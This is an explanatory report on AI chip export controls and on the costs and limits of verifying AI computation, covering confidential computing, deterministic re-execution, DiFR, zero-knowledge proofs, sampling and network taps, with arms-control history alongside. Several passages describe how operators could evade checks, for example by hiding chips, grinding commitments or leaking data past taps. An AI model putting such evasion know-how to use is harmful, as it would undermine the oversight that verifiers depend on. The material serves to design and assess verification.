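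Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20, partly because China wants its companies to use Chinese chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology in February 2026, describes the conditions on licences for the H200, a more powerful chip that Washington had since agreed to let companies sell to China. Sellers have to identify users further down the supply chain, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access. But buyers can move chips after import or hide behind shell companies, and the close ties between commercial and military research in China make the final use hard to verify.

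Beijing has restricted the H200 as well. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Beijing had allowed some imports, and several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each. NVIDIA has since stopped selling licensed H200s.

Fear of backdoors doesn't seem to be the only reason China restricts imports of American chips. NVIDIA still earned $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips to China in its latest quarter. If Chinese officials believed that American chips were generally unsafe, they would probably have blocked those purchases and kept the H200 out altogether. They may reasonably think a chip is safe for some uses and not others, but rationing imports also protects Chinese chipmakers while giving leading companies the computing power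 they need most.

### Did checks drive buyers away?

In all three industries, refusals and distrust explain more of the lost business than the cost of checking:

| Export | What checks required | What buyers couldn't get | How buyers responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites, 1999–2014 | Licences, launch monitors, control over American parts | Launches from China | Some bought satellites without listed American parts |
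| Encryption, 1990s | Reviews and licences | Strong encryption without American access | Many used foreign products or added their own protection |
| AI chips, since 2022 | Licences, checks on customers, now location tracking | The most advanced chips, for Chinese buyers | Smuggling, renting abroad and Chinese chips |

Satellites provide the best evidence that checking itself can reduce sales. Licence delays and the re-export rule affected customers in friendly countries whose purchases the United States did not want to prevent. But American companies' direct compliance costs were small, so these customers left mainly because they had to wait and lost control over their own product.

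Chinese buyers still wanted American AI chips after the United States refused to sell them. Transformer reports that traders in Shenzhen openly sold banned H100s, and smuggling on the scale estimated above would make little sense if buyers had good alternatives. They evaded the rules because they had no legal way to get enough American chips.

Customers outside China have mostly accepted closer checks so far. NVIDIA now makes neoclouds submit lists of their customers before it allocates chips. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a monitoring programme that cloud companies must join to become official partners. Demand for the chips exceeds supply, so a neocloud that refused would probably lose its allocation to one that agreed. Their acceptance therefore reflects the value of the chips as much as the light burden of the checks.

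The neoclouds' strongest reported complaint is about a limit on whom they can serve. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that NVIDIA told them to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, and quotes the response that "it will definitely hurt business". To comply, a company that earns 70% of its revenue from Chinese customers would have to find new customers outside China or turn away more than half of its Chinese business, which would matter far more to it than the price of a landmark.

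Location tracking could still drive buyers away if they expect it to lead to controls on whether their chips can run. Foster plans to propose a law requiring the system to verify an advanced chip's operating licence before the chip can connect. A foreign government might accept a chip that reports which country it is in but refuse one that Washington could prevent from running. Transformer raises the possibility that such fears would help Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, although Huawei's chips are still well behind NVIDIA's.

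The best test will be whether buyers outside China switch to other suppliers after NVIDIA begins to enforce its tracking requirement. If they stay while NVIDIA's chips are scarce but leave once Huawei or another company offers a good substitute, they will have accepted the checks only because NVIDIA had little competition.

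## How much do methods of verifying AI computation slow it down?

Verifying what an AI chip is computing slows the work by anything from under 1% to a factor of more than 10,000, depending on the method. A ping can show where the chip is, but not whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. To check the work itself, a verifier can require hardware that reports which software it is running, repeat some of the work, or demand a mathematical proof. The methods that slow the work least require more trust in somebody's hardware or more access to the operator's secrets.

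Most of the measurements are for inference, which means using a trained model to answer requests. Evidence about training is thinner.

### Confidential computing

In confidential computing, the processor encrypts a job's memory with keys that the machine's operator never has. The processor also produces an attestation of the software that the machine loaded at launch. If both sides have examined that software and it runs only approved models, the operator can't secretly replace it. After launch, the verifier still depends on the software to block or report violations.

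The verifier must also trust the chipmakers, which were Intel and NVIDIA in the tests by Asad and Grunseid. A bank that rents computers may be willing to do so. According to *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, rival states probably won't be, because they would doubt that a commercial vendor could resist foreign governments, or even its own.

Asad and Grunseid assumed that the protection works and measured only what it costs, on one machine with eight of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips:

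| Work | Set-up | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, one chip | Standard software | 34–39% less throughput |
| Inference, one chip | Adapted software | Under 1% less throughput |
| Inference, four chips | Adapted software | About 1.5% less throughput |
| Inference, eight chips | Adapted software | About 3% less throughput |
| Training, eight chips | 16-bit numbers | 10–13% more time per step |
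| Training, eight chips | 8-bit numbers | 24% more time per step |

If a training step takes 13% longer, throughput falls by about 12%. For the data centre in the earlier example, a 35% loss of throughput would cost $175 million a year, which is more than its profit.

The chips calculate as fast as before, but moving data or commands between the host computer and a chip, or between chips, takes longer because the hardware has to encrypt them at one end and decrypt them at the other.

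Most of the 34–39% loss came from waiting for data to be copied. A server normally copies each finished token back to the host computer while the chip works on the next one. With protection on, the standard software waited for every copy to finish, and in the busiest test the chip was in use 57% of the time instead of 74%. Asad and Grunseid removed nearly all of this loss by moving the copying to a separate worker.

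Encrypting traffic between chips causes the whole slowdown in training, and software can't remove that delay. In inference, traffic between chips causes the most delay while the model reads the prompt. With prompts of 1,024 tokens, the efficiency loss on eight chips was 14% for answers of 256 tokens and about 1% for answers of 2,048 tokens. The headline figure of 1 to 3% therefore applies to services that give long answers.

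Measurements on a single machine can't establish the overhead for large training runs, which use thousands of chips across many machines. Protected mode blocks direct transfers between a network card and a chip's memory, so data has to take a slower route through the host computer. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much time this adds.

Their employer has an interest in a low figure, so it helps to compare their results with another team's. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested two models on an older NVIDIA chip, the H100. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, measured as shares of the slower, protected rate. As shares of normal throughput, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%. The first token also took 22% and 28% longer to arrive.

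Wang and colleagues at Mozilla did not tune the software or look for the cause of the slowdown. Their result falls between Asad and Grunseid's tuned and untuned figures for one chip, so the two studies are compatible, although the difference in chips may also affect the results. An operator who switches protection on without tuning the software should expect a loss closer to 15% than to 1%.

### Repeating the work

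Re-execution is the most direct check. The operator records a job's inputs and result, and a verifier runs the job again on a computer it trusts. If the results differ, the operator may have lied about the model, the data or the settings.

Results can also differ when nobody has cheated. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the other 4 changes nothing. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds up to 1,010.

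AI chips add up millions of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the size of the job, and the order affects the rounding. Servers group requests from different customers into batches, so the rounding in one customer's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. The differences are tiny, but sometimes two possible next tokens have almost equal scores and rounding decides between them. From that point, two answers to the same prompt can diverge completely. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its top-scoring token, and produced 80 different outputs.

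An operator can prevent this by making the chips add in a fixed order, which slows the calculation. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. This mode reduced throughput by 24 to 36% on a model with 8 billion parameters. When only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a reproducible answer, the whole batch had to run in deterministic mode, and throughput fell from 931 tokens per second to 415.

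LLM-42 generates tokens with a fast method whose output can vary, then recomputes them in short, fixed-size blocks and redoes any that differ. In a test where one of 11 requests had to be reproducible, it produced 911 tokens per second, 2% less than with no reproducibility requirement.

That saving is of little use for random checks. If the verifier picks which answers to repeat after the operator has produced them, the operator has to make every answer reproducible. With all requests reproducible, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads. On the eighth, SGLang's deterministic mode lost 36% and LLM-42 was 6% slower than that, for a total loss of about 40%.

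Existing deterministic modes also don't always work. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) varied the batch size, the way the server split up long prompts, and its reuse of stored results. On one small model, all four deterministic set-ups they tested gave mismatches in every category. On another model, one set-up matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between generating an answer token by token and processing the finished answer in one pass. A verifier would want the single pass because it is faster, so this mismatch could make an honest operator look guilty.

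Qin and colleagues built a system, Vosti, with a computer-checked proof that batching and scheduling can't change the results. Its outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as the deterministic modes of vLLM, another serving program, but more slowly than the ordinary modes of either program. It also runs on only one chip, whereas large models need several.

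*A System Overview* proposes leaving the operator's software at full speed and recording what the verifier needs to reproduce the rounding. The chip type, software versions and division of work between chips rarely change. During inference only the batch size varies from moment to moment, so the operator can log one extra number per step. Naci Cankaya, who wrote the paper, has demonstrated exact replay this way on a 4-billion-parameter model, with software not yet optimised for speed. The operator loses almost no throughput, but the verifier may need a lot of time to imitate another chip's arithmetic.

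One reader of the draft objected that exact replay would have to work for every component of every training run, which could force developers to freeze their software. Cankaya replied that inference normally gives identical results if conditions stay the same, but accepted that training is a different problem and suggested starting with inference.

At least one study has measured the overhead of verifying training. Xia and colleagues describe a system that records intermediate results during fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and later repeats random blocks in trusted hardware. The overhead is 11 to 36%. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the records take up 179 to 304 GB for every 2,048 training examples, or roughly 90 to 150 MB per example.

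### Checking answers without an exact match

DiFR measures how far an answer departs from what the declared model should have produced, so it doesn't require identical results. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the server adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. A starting number called the "seed" determines the whole sequence of noise. A verifier that knows the seed can add the same noise to the scores from its own copy of the model.

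For example, the verifier's totals might be 5.02 for "cat", 5.01 for "dog" and 2.30 for "fish". If the operator's answer is "dog", the shortfall is 0.01, and rounding could easily explain it. A shortfall of 2.72 for "fish" would be suspicious. The verifier averages the shortfalls over many tokens, so it can also detect a small but persistent change.

Karvonen and colleagues found that when the operator was honest, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Operators can cut costs by storing a model's weights with 4 bits each instead of 16, and DiFR detected this almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Detecting subtler shortcuts took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

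The operator's software needs no changes if it uses a known seed. The verifier runs the finished answer through the model in one pass, typically at three to five times the throughput of generation, so a check takes about a fifth to a third as much computing as generating the answer.

DiFR is weaker when the operator and the verifier use different hardware. With one of the three models, ordinary differences between two types of chip hid the smallest changes, such as slightly more randomness. DiFR also needs a full copy of the model, which a company would not give to a rival, so the check would have to run somewhere the verifier can't copy the model from. And DiFR tests only the answers it receives, so an operator could pass every check while using other chips, or spare time on the same ones, for undeclared work.

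### Zero-knowledge proofs

The verifier of a zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics and on the correctness of the proof software, and needs neither the model nor a trusted chip. Some systems also start from shared public parameters, and whoever generated these could forge proofs if they kept the secret numbers used to create them.

The prover first turns the computation into a long list of equations. It then commits to the numbers involved by publishing a short fingerprint that no other set of numbers could feasibly match. Finally, it answers random challenges that it could pass only if the equations hold. In one common technique, each challenge halves the number of terms in the sum that the prover has to justify, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 challenges. The verifier does little work for each challenge, but the prover has to process every term.

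Xia and colleagues give four reasons why proving takes so much longer than computing:

- AI chips are fastest with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proofs use exact whole-number arithmetic on values of 31 to 256 bits. The fastest parts of the chip usually sit idle.
- The proof covers every intermediate value as well as the result. For one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion parameters, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and it has to work through the model one layer at a time to fit on a chip.
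- Committing to these values is slow. Committing to and proving one set of 268 million numbers took 463 seconds on a powerful server.
- The values often don't fit in the chip's memory, so the prover has to keep moving them in and out.

Xia and colleagues' own fine-tuning tests gave much higher multiples than the thousandfold figure from VeriLoRA's developers. For inference with a 7-billion-parameter model, they found that proving one layer with zkLLM took 249 to 341 times as long as running it. At that speed, proving all 32 layers for a 2,048-token text would take about 25 minutes, whereas zkLLM's developers had reported 13 minutes for a larger model. For another prover, DeepProve, the independent test came within 11% of the developers' figure.

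A company called Attestable states in a blog post that it can prove 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. That would be about 20 times as fast per token as zkLLM's published figure, on a model more than twice as large. This is the only entry marked as coming from a vendor in the survey's table of reported overheads. Xia and colleagues did not test the claim, and they warn that figures from different systems are not directly comparable. If Attestable's figure is accurate, zero-knowledge proofs of inference will be much more practical than the other figures suggest.

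Speeding up one part of a prover may do little to reduce total proving time. Xia and colleagues made four engineering changes to zkLLM, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and total proving time fell only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. Designers of chips built for proving report speed-ups of hundreds of times for some tasks, but only three of the 20 accelerator designs in the survey had results for an AI model.

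A valid proof can also show less than a customer expects. An operator could choose weights that make a large model behave like a much smaller one and still truthfully prove that it ran a model of the declared size.

Some researchers save time by proving only part of each computation. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divide a model's computation into parts and commit to the values that pass between them. The prover then proves the first and last parts and a random selection of the rest. For a model with 1.1 billion parameters, proving 7 of 47 parts took 22% as long as proving them all.

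On a model with 70 billion parameters, Lim and Yong proved 5 of 163 parts in 1,259 seconds. If one of the middle parts was false, that proof had only a 1.9% chance of including it. If the same part was false every time, a verifier would need about 160 independent audits to have a 95% chance of checking it at least once, which would take 56 hours at that speed. Their system also doesn't hide the private values, so the saving comes with some loss of secrecy.

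*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds. The operator commits to all the values inside the model, and the verifier checks a few random paths from the output back to the input. The method is designed to reveal whether the operator used a substantially different model, but it too exposes some of the model's internal values. Anchuri and colleagues suggest using it where the verifier can repeat the check and penalise operators who cheat.

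### How far random samples can reduce the cost

The verifier doesn't have to check everything. Suppose it checks a random share s of the recorded work, and checking a piece takes m times as much computing as doing it. The checks then add about

s × m

to the original computing. Each violating piece escapes with probability 1 − s. If there are k violating pieces, they all escape with probability (1 − s)^k, so the chance of catching at least one is

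1 − (1 − s)^k

Fully re-executing a piece of work takes about as much computing as the original did (m is about 1), so checking a random 1% of the work adds about 1% to the computing. If the operator breaks the rule in 500 pieces, the verifier then has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one of them.

With zero-knowledge proofs at m = 1,000, checking 1% of the work would take ten times as much computing as the work itself. Checking 0.01% would reduce the overhead to 10%, but the verifier would then have the same 99.3% chance of catching the operator only if there were about 50,000 violating pieces. With 500, the chance would be 5%.

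For small samples, 99.3% certainty requires about 5/s violating pieces. The next table applies this to a verifier that can spend 1% of the original computing on checks:

| Method | Relative cost of a check (m) | Share it can check (s) | Violating pieces needed for 99.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass check, as in DiFR | 0.25 | 4% | About 120 |
| Full re-execution | 1 | 1% | 500 |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | 300 | 0.003% | 150,000 |
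| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | 1,000 | 0.001% | 500,000 |

In a very large fleet, checking even a tiny share of requests gives a large sample. *A System Overview* describes a hypothetical fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. If 100 of those chips (0.05%) produced proofs at zkLLM's published speed, they could check about 11,000 requests a day. If no proof failed in a day, a verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rule.

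Even 0.028% of 17 billion requests is almost 5 million. Sampling is therefore good at detecting violations that require a lot of computing, such as training a large model, but poor at detecting a single request for help with a weapon.

The formula also assumes that the operator can't predict the sample. If the operator's own commitments determine which parts it must prove, the operator can keep altering those commitments slightly until the sample misses the false parts. Lim and Yong found that each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a small model. The verifier should therefore choose the random sample only after the operator has committed to its records.

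Checks can also miss violations or raise false alarms. If a check detects only half of the violations it examines, the operator can hide about twice as many. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated DiFR at a false-alarm rate of 1%, at which 1,000 checks on an honest operator would produce about ten false alarms. The verifier would need longer samples or a second test before accusing anyone.

Finally, s × m leaves out the overhead of keeping the records. The fine-tuning system's 11 to 36% overhead remains large even if the verifier repeats very little of the work.

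### Network taps, commitments and sampled checks

*A System Overview* combines random checks with a record that the operator can't rewrite. It is meant for states that don't trust each other's chips, and it could be added to existing data centres. The design for inference works as follows:

1. The operator groups a few hundred AI chips into a closed unit. All data entering or leaving the unit passes through a monitored link.
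2. A network tap, a simple device that copies the traffic on the link, calculates a short fingerprint of each group of data packets. It sends only the fingerprints to the verifier.
3. The operator keeps the traffic itself, or a way to recreate it, and a list of what each stretch contained. It also recalculates the fingerprints to make sure the tap isn't leaking anything else.
4. The verifier picks fingerprints at random. The operator must supply the matching data to a sealed computer room inside its own data centre.
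5. Separate computers, trusted by the operator, the verifier and a third party, repeat the work and check whether it broke a rule. The room releases a result only if they agree.

An operator that can't produce data matching a fingerprint fails the check. If the data match but repeating the work gives a different result, the two sides have to investigate, because a technical fault is also possible.

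Both sides have to agree on a few simple optical parts that both can take apart and inspect, such as one-way links and glass splitters that copy a signal, but neither has to trust a complicated chip made by the other. The equipment also needs guards, cameras and sensors to prevent anyone from rewiring it. Stock exchanges already use network taps to record trading, but nobody has yet built the whole system for AI.

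The overhead has therefore not been measured. Copying the signal should slow the chips only slightly, because the taps are on the link that carries prompts and answers, not on the much busier links between chips. The operator would mainly pay for equipment, storage, guards and the sealed room. Cankaya wants to keep the total below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware.

Some optional checks would interrupt work. For example, the verifier could check that a unit holds no hidden program or data by filling all its memory with random numbers and then asking for some of them back. Cankaya estimates this would take tens of minutes for the main memory and hours for the disks. A half-hour check every week would use 0.3% of the unit's running time.

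Training is harder to monitor because the chips exchange far more data. The closed unit might have to include a whole training cluster, or the verifier would have to take random samples from the busiest links. The operator might also try to send data past the taps using radio signals or power cables. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to limit such leaks to less than a few kilobits per second, but not to stop them entirely.

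### Computers that nobody declared

All these overheads are shares of the work on computers the verifier knows about. On an undeclared computer, s is zero, so the verifier has no chance of catching violations, however many there are. A state that hid 5% of its chips could break the rules on them undetected, even if the verifier repeated every computation on the other 95%.

Cankaya agreed with a reader that the design doesn't cover unknown data centres, and described the problem as more political than technical. Finding these data centres would take other evidence, such as records of chip sales or inspections of suspicious buildings, and throughput figures don't include the cost of that search.

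### How the methods compare

The costs below have different bases, so they can't be ranked by percentage alone:

| Method | What it shows | What the verifier must trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing, inference | Which software the machine loaded | The chip makers | 1–3% of throughput if well configured and 30–40% if not, on Blackwell; 15–17.5% on an untuned H100 |
| Confidential computing, training | Which software the machine loaded | The chip makers | 10–13% more time per step with 16-bit numbers, on eight chips |
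| Re-execution with identical results | The recorded job gives the declared result | The computer that repeats it | 24–36% of throughput in SGLang, plus the repeated work |
| DiFR | The answers fit the declared model and settings | Its own copy of the model | Nothing extra for the operator; a fifth to a third of the original computing for each answer checked |
| Zero-knowledge proof, inference | An exact computation, with private inputs hidden | Cryptography and the proof software | 249–341 times the ordinary running time, for one layer |
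| Zero-knowledge proof, fine-tuning | An exact training step, with private inputs hidden | Cryptography and the proof software | About 1,000 times the ordinary running time according to its developers; 5,000–11,100 times in Xia and colleagues' tests |
| Network taps with sampled checks | Sampled traffic from declared machines matches the declared work | Its own computers, simple optical parts and physical guards | Not yet measured |

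## Which costs besides money and speed decide whether verification is accepted?

Some methods of checking AI computation reduce a data centre's throughput by only a few percent. A government could still refuse them because they might expose its secrets or lead to false accusations.

In arms control, the financial cost of verification seems rarely to have been the main obstacle. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) leaves the monitoring budget out of its model because it is usually negligible beside the cost of weapons and war. Coe and Vaynman suspect, but don't test, that this cost seldom rules out a deal. The International Atomic Energy Agency budgets €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026, while the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016.

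Companies have been more sensitive to overhead. Some stayed small to avoid audits, and software developers left out defences that slowed programs by 10%. An AI agreement would bind governments, but much of its cost would fall on companies that sell throughput, and they would lobby hard against losing a third of it. An overhead of a few percent is therefore unlikely to block an agreement by itself, but a much larger one could. Protecting secrets can also add overhead, because zero-knowledge proofs, which hide the most, are the slowest method.

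### Why good inspections can be dangerous to accept

Coe and Vaynman model two states, one of which might secretly arm while the other monitors it. Monitoring must be good enough to deter secret arming, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain more from attacking, or from an arms race, than from keeping the agreement.

In the earlier worked example, an actor with no overhead complies once the chance of detection exceeds 20%. Suppose inspections with more than a 15% chance of detection would also show a rival where to strike. No agreement would then be possible, even if inspections were free. If a better procedure raised the safe limit to 30%, an agreement would be possible with any chance of detection between 20% and 30%.

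Coe and Vaynman show that without this conflict between transparency and security, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The state could accept more monitoring until cheating was no longer worthwhile, and the monitoring would never have to be perfect. The result assumes that monitoring never leads to a false accusation.

Their main recent case is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The Iraqi office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could hardly investigate the concealment without learning how he was protected. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discussed whether giving in to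 inspectors would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could report it. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, partly because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military planes. Britain resisted inspections because they would have revealed that some of its military stocks had fallen dangerously low, and France would then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

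A narrower inspection proposal helped produce the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspecting almost any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. In the second round, the United States proposed access to one production plant, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders also concluded that their military's objections were more about hiding bureaucratic waste and incompetence than protecting Soviet power.

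The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This figure measures the size of the races, so we can't infer from it how much of that spending secrecy caused.

### Is secrecy the real obstacle?

Some scholars think political will matters more. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before anyone can seriously consider how to enforce it. Trachtenberg's *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the status quo that the United States wants to preserve.

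Coe and Vaynman's model already assumes that the two states want different things. Both can still avoid the cost of an arms race, and with enough monitoring neither has to trust the other. This answers Trachtenberg only if both expect the race to be costly and inconclusive. Daley (2026) applies the argument to AI in *Proving the Negative* and accepts that a country expecting a decisive and lasting lead would have little reason to join an agreement.

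Coe and Vaynman also claim that the 2003 war would have been avoided if inspections had not threatened Saddam's regime. A Duck of Minerva blog post replying to a different paper says that Saddam took credible steps to reopen negotiations just before the war and that the Bush administration ignored them. If that is right, even full inspections might not have prevented the invasion.

Leaders can also change how much risk they are willing to take. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can lead rivals to gamble on intensive verification. The missile treaty fits this explanation too, because Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader between the two rounds of talks. Secrecy was an obstacle in all these cases, but better inspection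 procedures alone may not have overcome it.

### Hiding model weights and user data

AI data centres contain the kind of commercial secrets that drug companies feared losing under the biological weapons protocol, and may also contain military secrets. Daley warns that a verifier measuring chip use could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its training. A rival could also store records that look harmless today and analyse them later with stronger AI.

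Harack and colleagues assume that an agreement might have to cover even the AI used by armed forces and intelligence agencies. Both of their main designs use fingerprints of the operator's code, model weights and data, much like the network-tap proposal. But the operator supplies the originals to a neutral data centre that both sides build and secure together, and only the test results leave it. The fingerprints can come from confidential computing on existing AI chips or from new devices on the network.

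*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes similar protected computers. It also proposes sensors that measure a chip's power use without reading its data, and ways for employees to report violations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour a secure processor attached to each AI chip. The researchers' estimates of how soon these designs could be ready vary widely:

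| Design | What protects the secrets | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing on existing chips | Encryption by the chip | Available on some leading chips, but may not withstand attack by a determined state |
| New security features inside chips | Encryption by the chip | Several years |
| Network devices | The verifier sees only fingerprints and test results | Perhaps several months for the devices; a few years for a full system |
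| Secure processor attached to each chip | It can check the work without revealing it | Under two years to design and test one version |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Limits on what staff may disclose | Little preparation |

The estimates for new chip features and network devices come from Harack and colleagues, who think states could verify rules for data centres after five years of serious effort. They also say the difficulty, cost and time of deploying the network devices widely are still uncertain. Scher and Thiergart gave the two-year estimate, but expect the vast majority of methods to need years of research.

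Spending on this research has been small. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions $4.1 million in grants for secure processors in 2024 and a further $2 million to $10 million expected for hardware mechanisms in 2025. Installing the equipment would cost far more, since precise checks might require a sensor on every AI chip. If each sensor cost $100, equipping 4 million chips would cost $400 million, or about 0.3% of the price of the chips at $30,000 each. That overhead would be tolerable, but the $100 price is an assumption until somebody designs a sensor that works.

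Privacy can be an obstacle to verification even when the added expense is tiny. To repeat a sample of past work, the verifier needs the operator to keep customers' prompts, which might include medical records or classified intelligence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that storing them would add around 0.01% or less to the cost of running the model, yet some customers choose services that promise to keep nothing. The operator could delete the data after a few days, which would leave the verifier less time to investigate, or let large customers store their own, which would rely on more people to keep honest records.

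The location of chips can be sensitive too, because an army that depends on AI won't want a rival to know where they all are. Harack and colleagues suggest putting the chips in sealed, monitored containers that the army can move to secret places. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats this as less of a problem, noting that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But those states could deter attacks on the bases by threatening nuclear retaliation, and a state may doubt that it could deter sabotage of its data centres in the same way.

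### When rivals don't trust each other's chips

Chinese officials' suspicions about NVIDIA's H20 reflect a problem that any AI agreement between rivals would face. A verifier can't check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, according to Harack and colleagues. The verifier could take apart a random sample of chips, but it would also need a trusted design to compare them with, and chip companies guard their designs closely.

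Even honest manufacturers make mistakes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and related protections. Software updates usually can't fix hardware flaws, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

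Rivals could agree more easily on simple devices that sit outside the AI chip. These don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so both sides could supervise production in an older factory. Each side would still worry that the other had added a way to spy on or sabotage its data centres. Proposed remedies include a single published design for both sides and inspectors who take apart randomly chosen devices.

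The two sides can also repeat sampled work on computers from their own suppliers. If the operator, the verifier and a third party each repeat the same 1% of the work, the checks add about 3% to the original computing, instead of the 1% that a single repeat would add. This assumes that all three sets of chips are equally efficient, and it leaves out the engineering needed to make the operator's code run on the others.

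Exactly emulating a rival's AI chip takes around 10,000 times as much computing as using the real one, according to an expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. At that rate, a verifier willing to use 1% as much computing as the original work could check only a millionth of it. The verifier would probably do better to run a few of the operator's chips under its own guard and compare some of their results with those from other hardware. A hidden flaw might escape that comparison, but it would have to produce believable results on computers that the operator doesn't control.

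### Freezing the software

A reader of the network-tap proposal feared that exact reproduction would freeze developers' software, because old work is easiest to repeat if the software never changes. A developer that improved its training code would have to wait until the verifier's computers could reproduce the new version. Serious work might then move to unmonitored machines.

Exact reproduction restricts how developers work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists six reasons the same model can give different answers, with a remedy for each. In some models, the other requests in a batch affect which part of the model handles a given request, so the verifier has to repeat the whole batch. The simplest remedy for rounding differences is to convert the model to whole numbers. A team that discovered a faster method incompatible with these remedies would have to give it up or persuade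 the verifier to change the rules.

But reproducibility is compatible with advanced research. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure, using Google's own chips, which have long supported determinism. Developers who use other chips may lose more speed.

Another reply to the objection is that the verifier can check random samples and accept small differences, as DiFR does for inference. Accepting small differences matters more here than sampling, because sampling alone would still require all the work to be reproducible.

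Tolerance is harder to apply to training, where small differences can build up over a long run. The verifier can re-run short segments from saved records, so the differences have less time to grow. However, an operator might forge records of training it never did, and researchers are still developing tests to catch this. Until those tests are reliable, the objection remains strong for training.

An exemption for small projects would ease the problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Researchers could try new methods freely on a few hundred chips and make them checkable only before a large run. But developers might split a large project into smaller ones to qualify for the exemption.

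### Waiting for permission to release a model

Governments may also want to examine a model before the public can use it. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

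A review can shorten a developer's lead over its rivals even if it doesn't reduce throughput. If a model would stay ahead for six months, a 30-day delay uses up about a sixth of that lead. The loss is smaller if competitors face the same delay, or if the government examines the model while the company is still finishing its own tests. Foreign developers outside the framework would gain on everyone inside it.

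Developers may comply with a review even if they find the delay unacceptable, because refusing could cost them more. Suppose a 30-day delay costs a company $100 million, and refusing carries a 20% risk of a forced withdrawal that would cost $1 billion. The expected cost of refusing is $200 million, so the company complies even if it gains nothing from the review. From its compliance, an observer could conclude only that the delay costs the company less than $200 million.

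Anthropic's withdrawal is even weaker evidence of tolerance, because the company was obeying a binding order. Better evidence would come from developers that kept offering early access after the government credibly dropped the threat of export controls. In early November 2026 the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), so outsiders can't easily tell how long the reviews take or whether any company has declined one.

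A state being checked under an international agreement might want the verifier to wait, because details of a training run are less valuable to a rival once the methods are out of date. Harack and colleagues therefore treat the length of the delay as something for states to negotiate. But Daley points out that it is too late for a warning if the verifier detects a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

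### Why false alarms can cost more than slow machines

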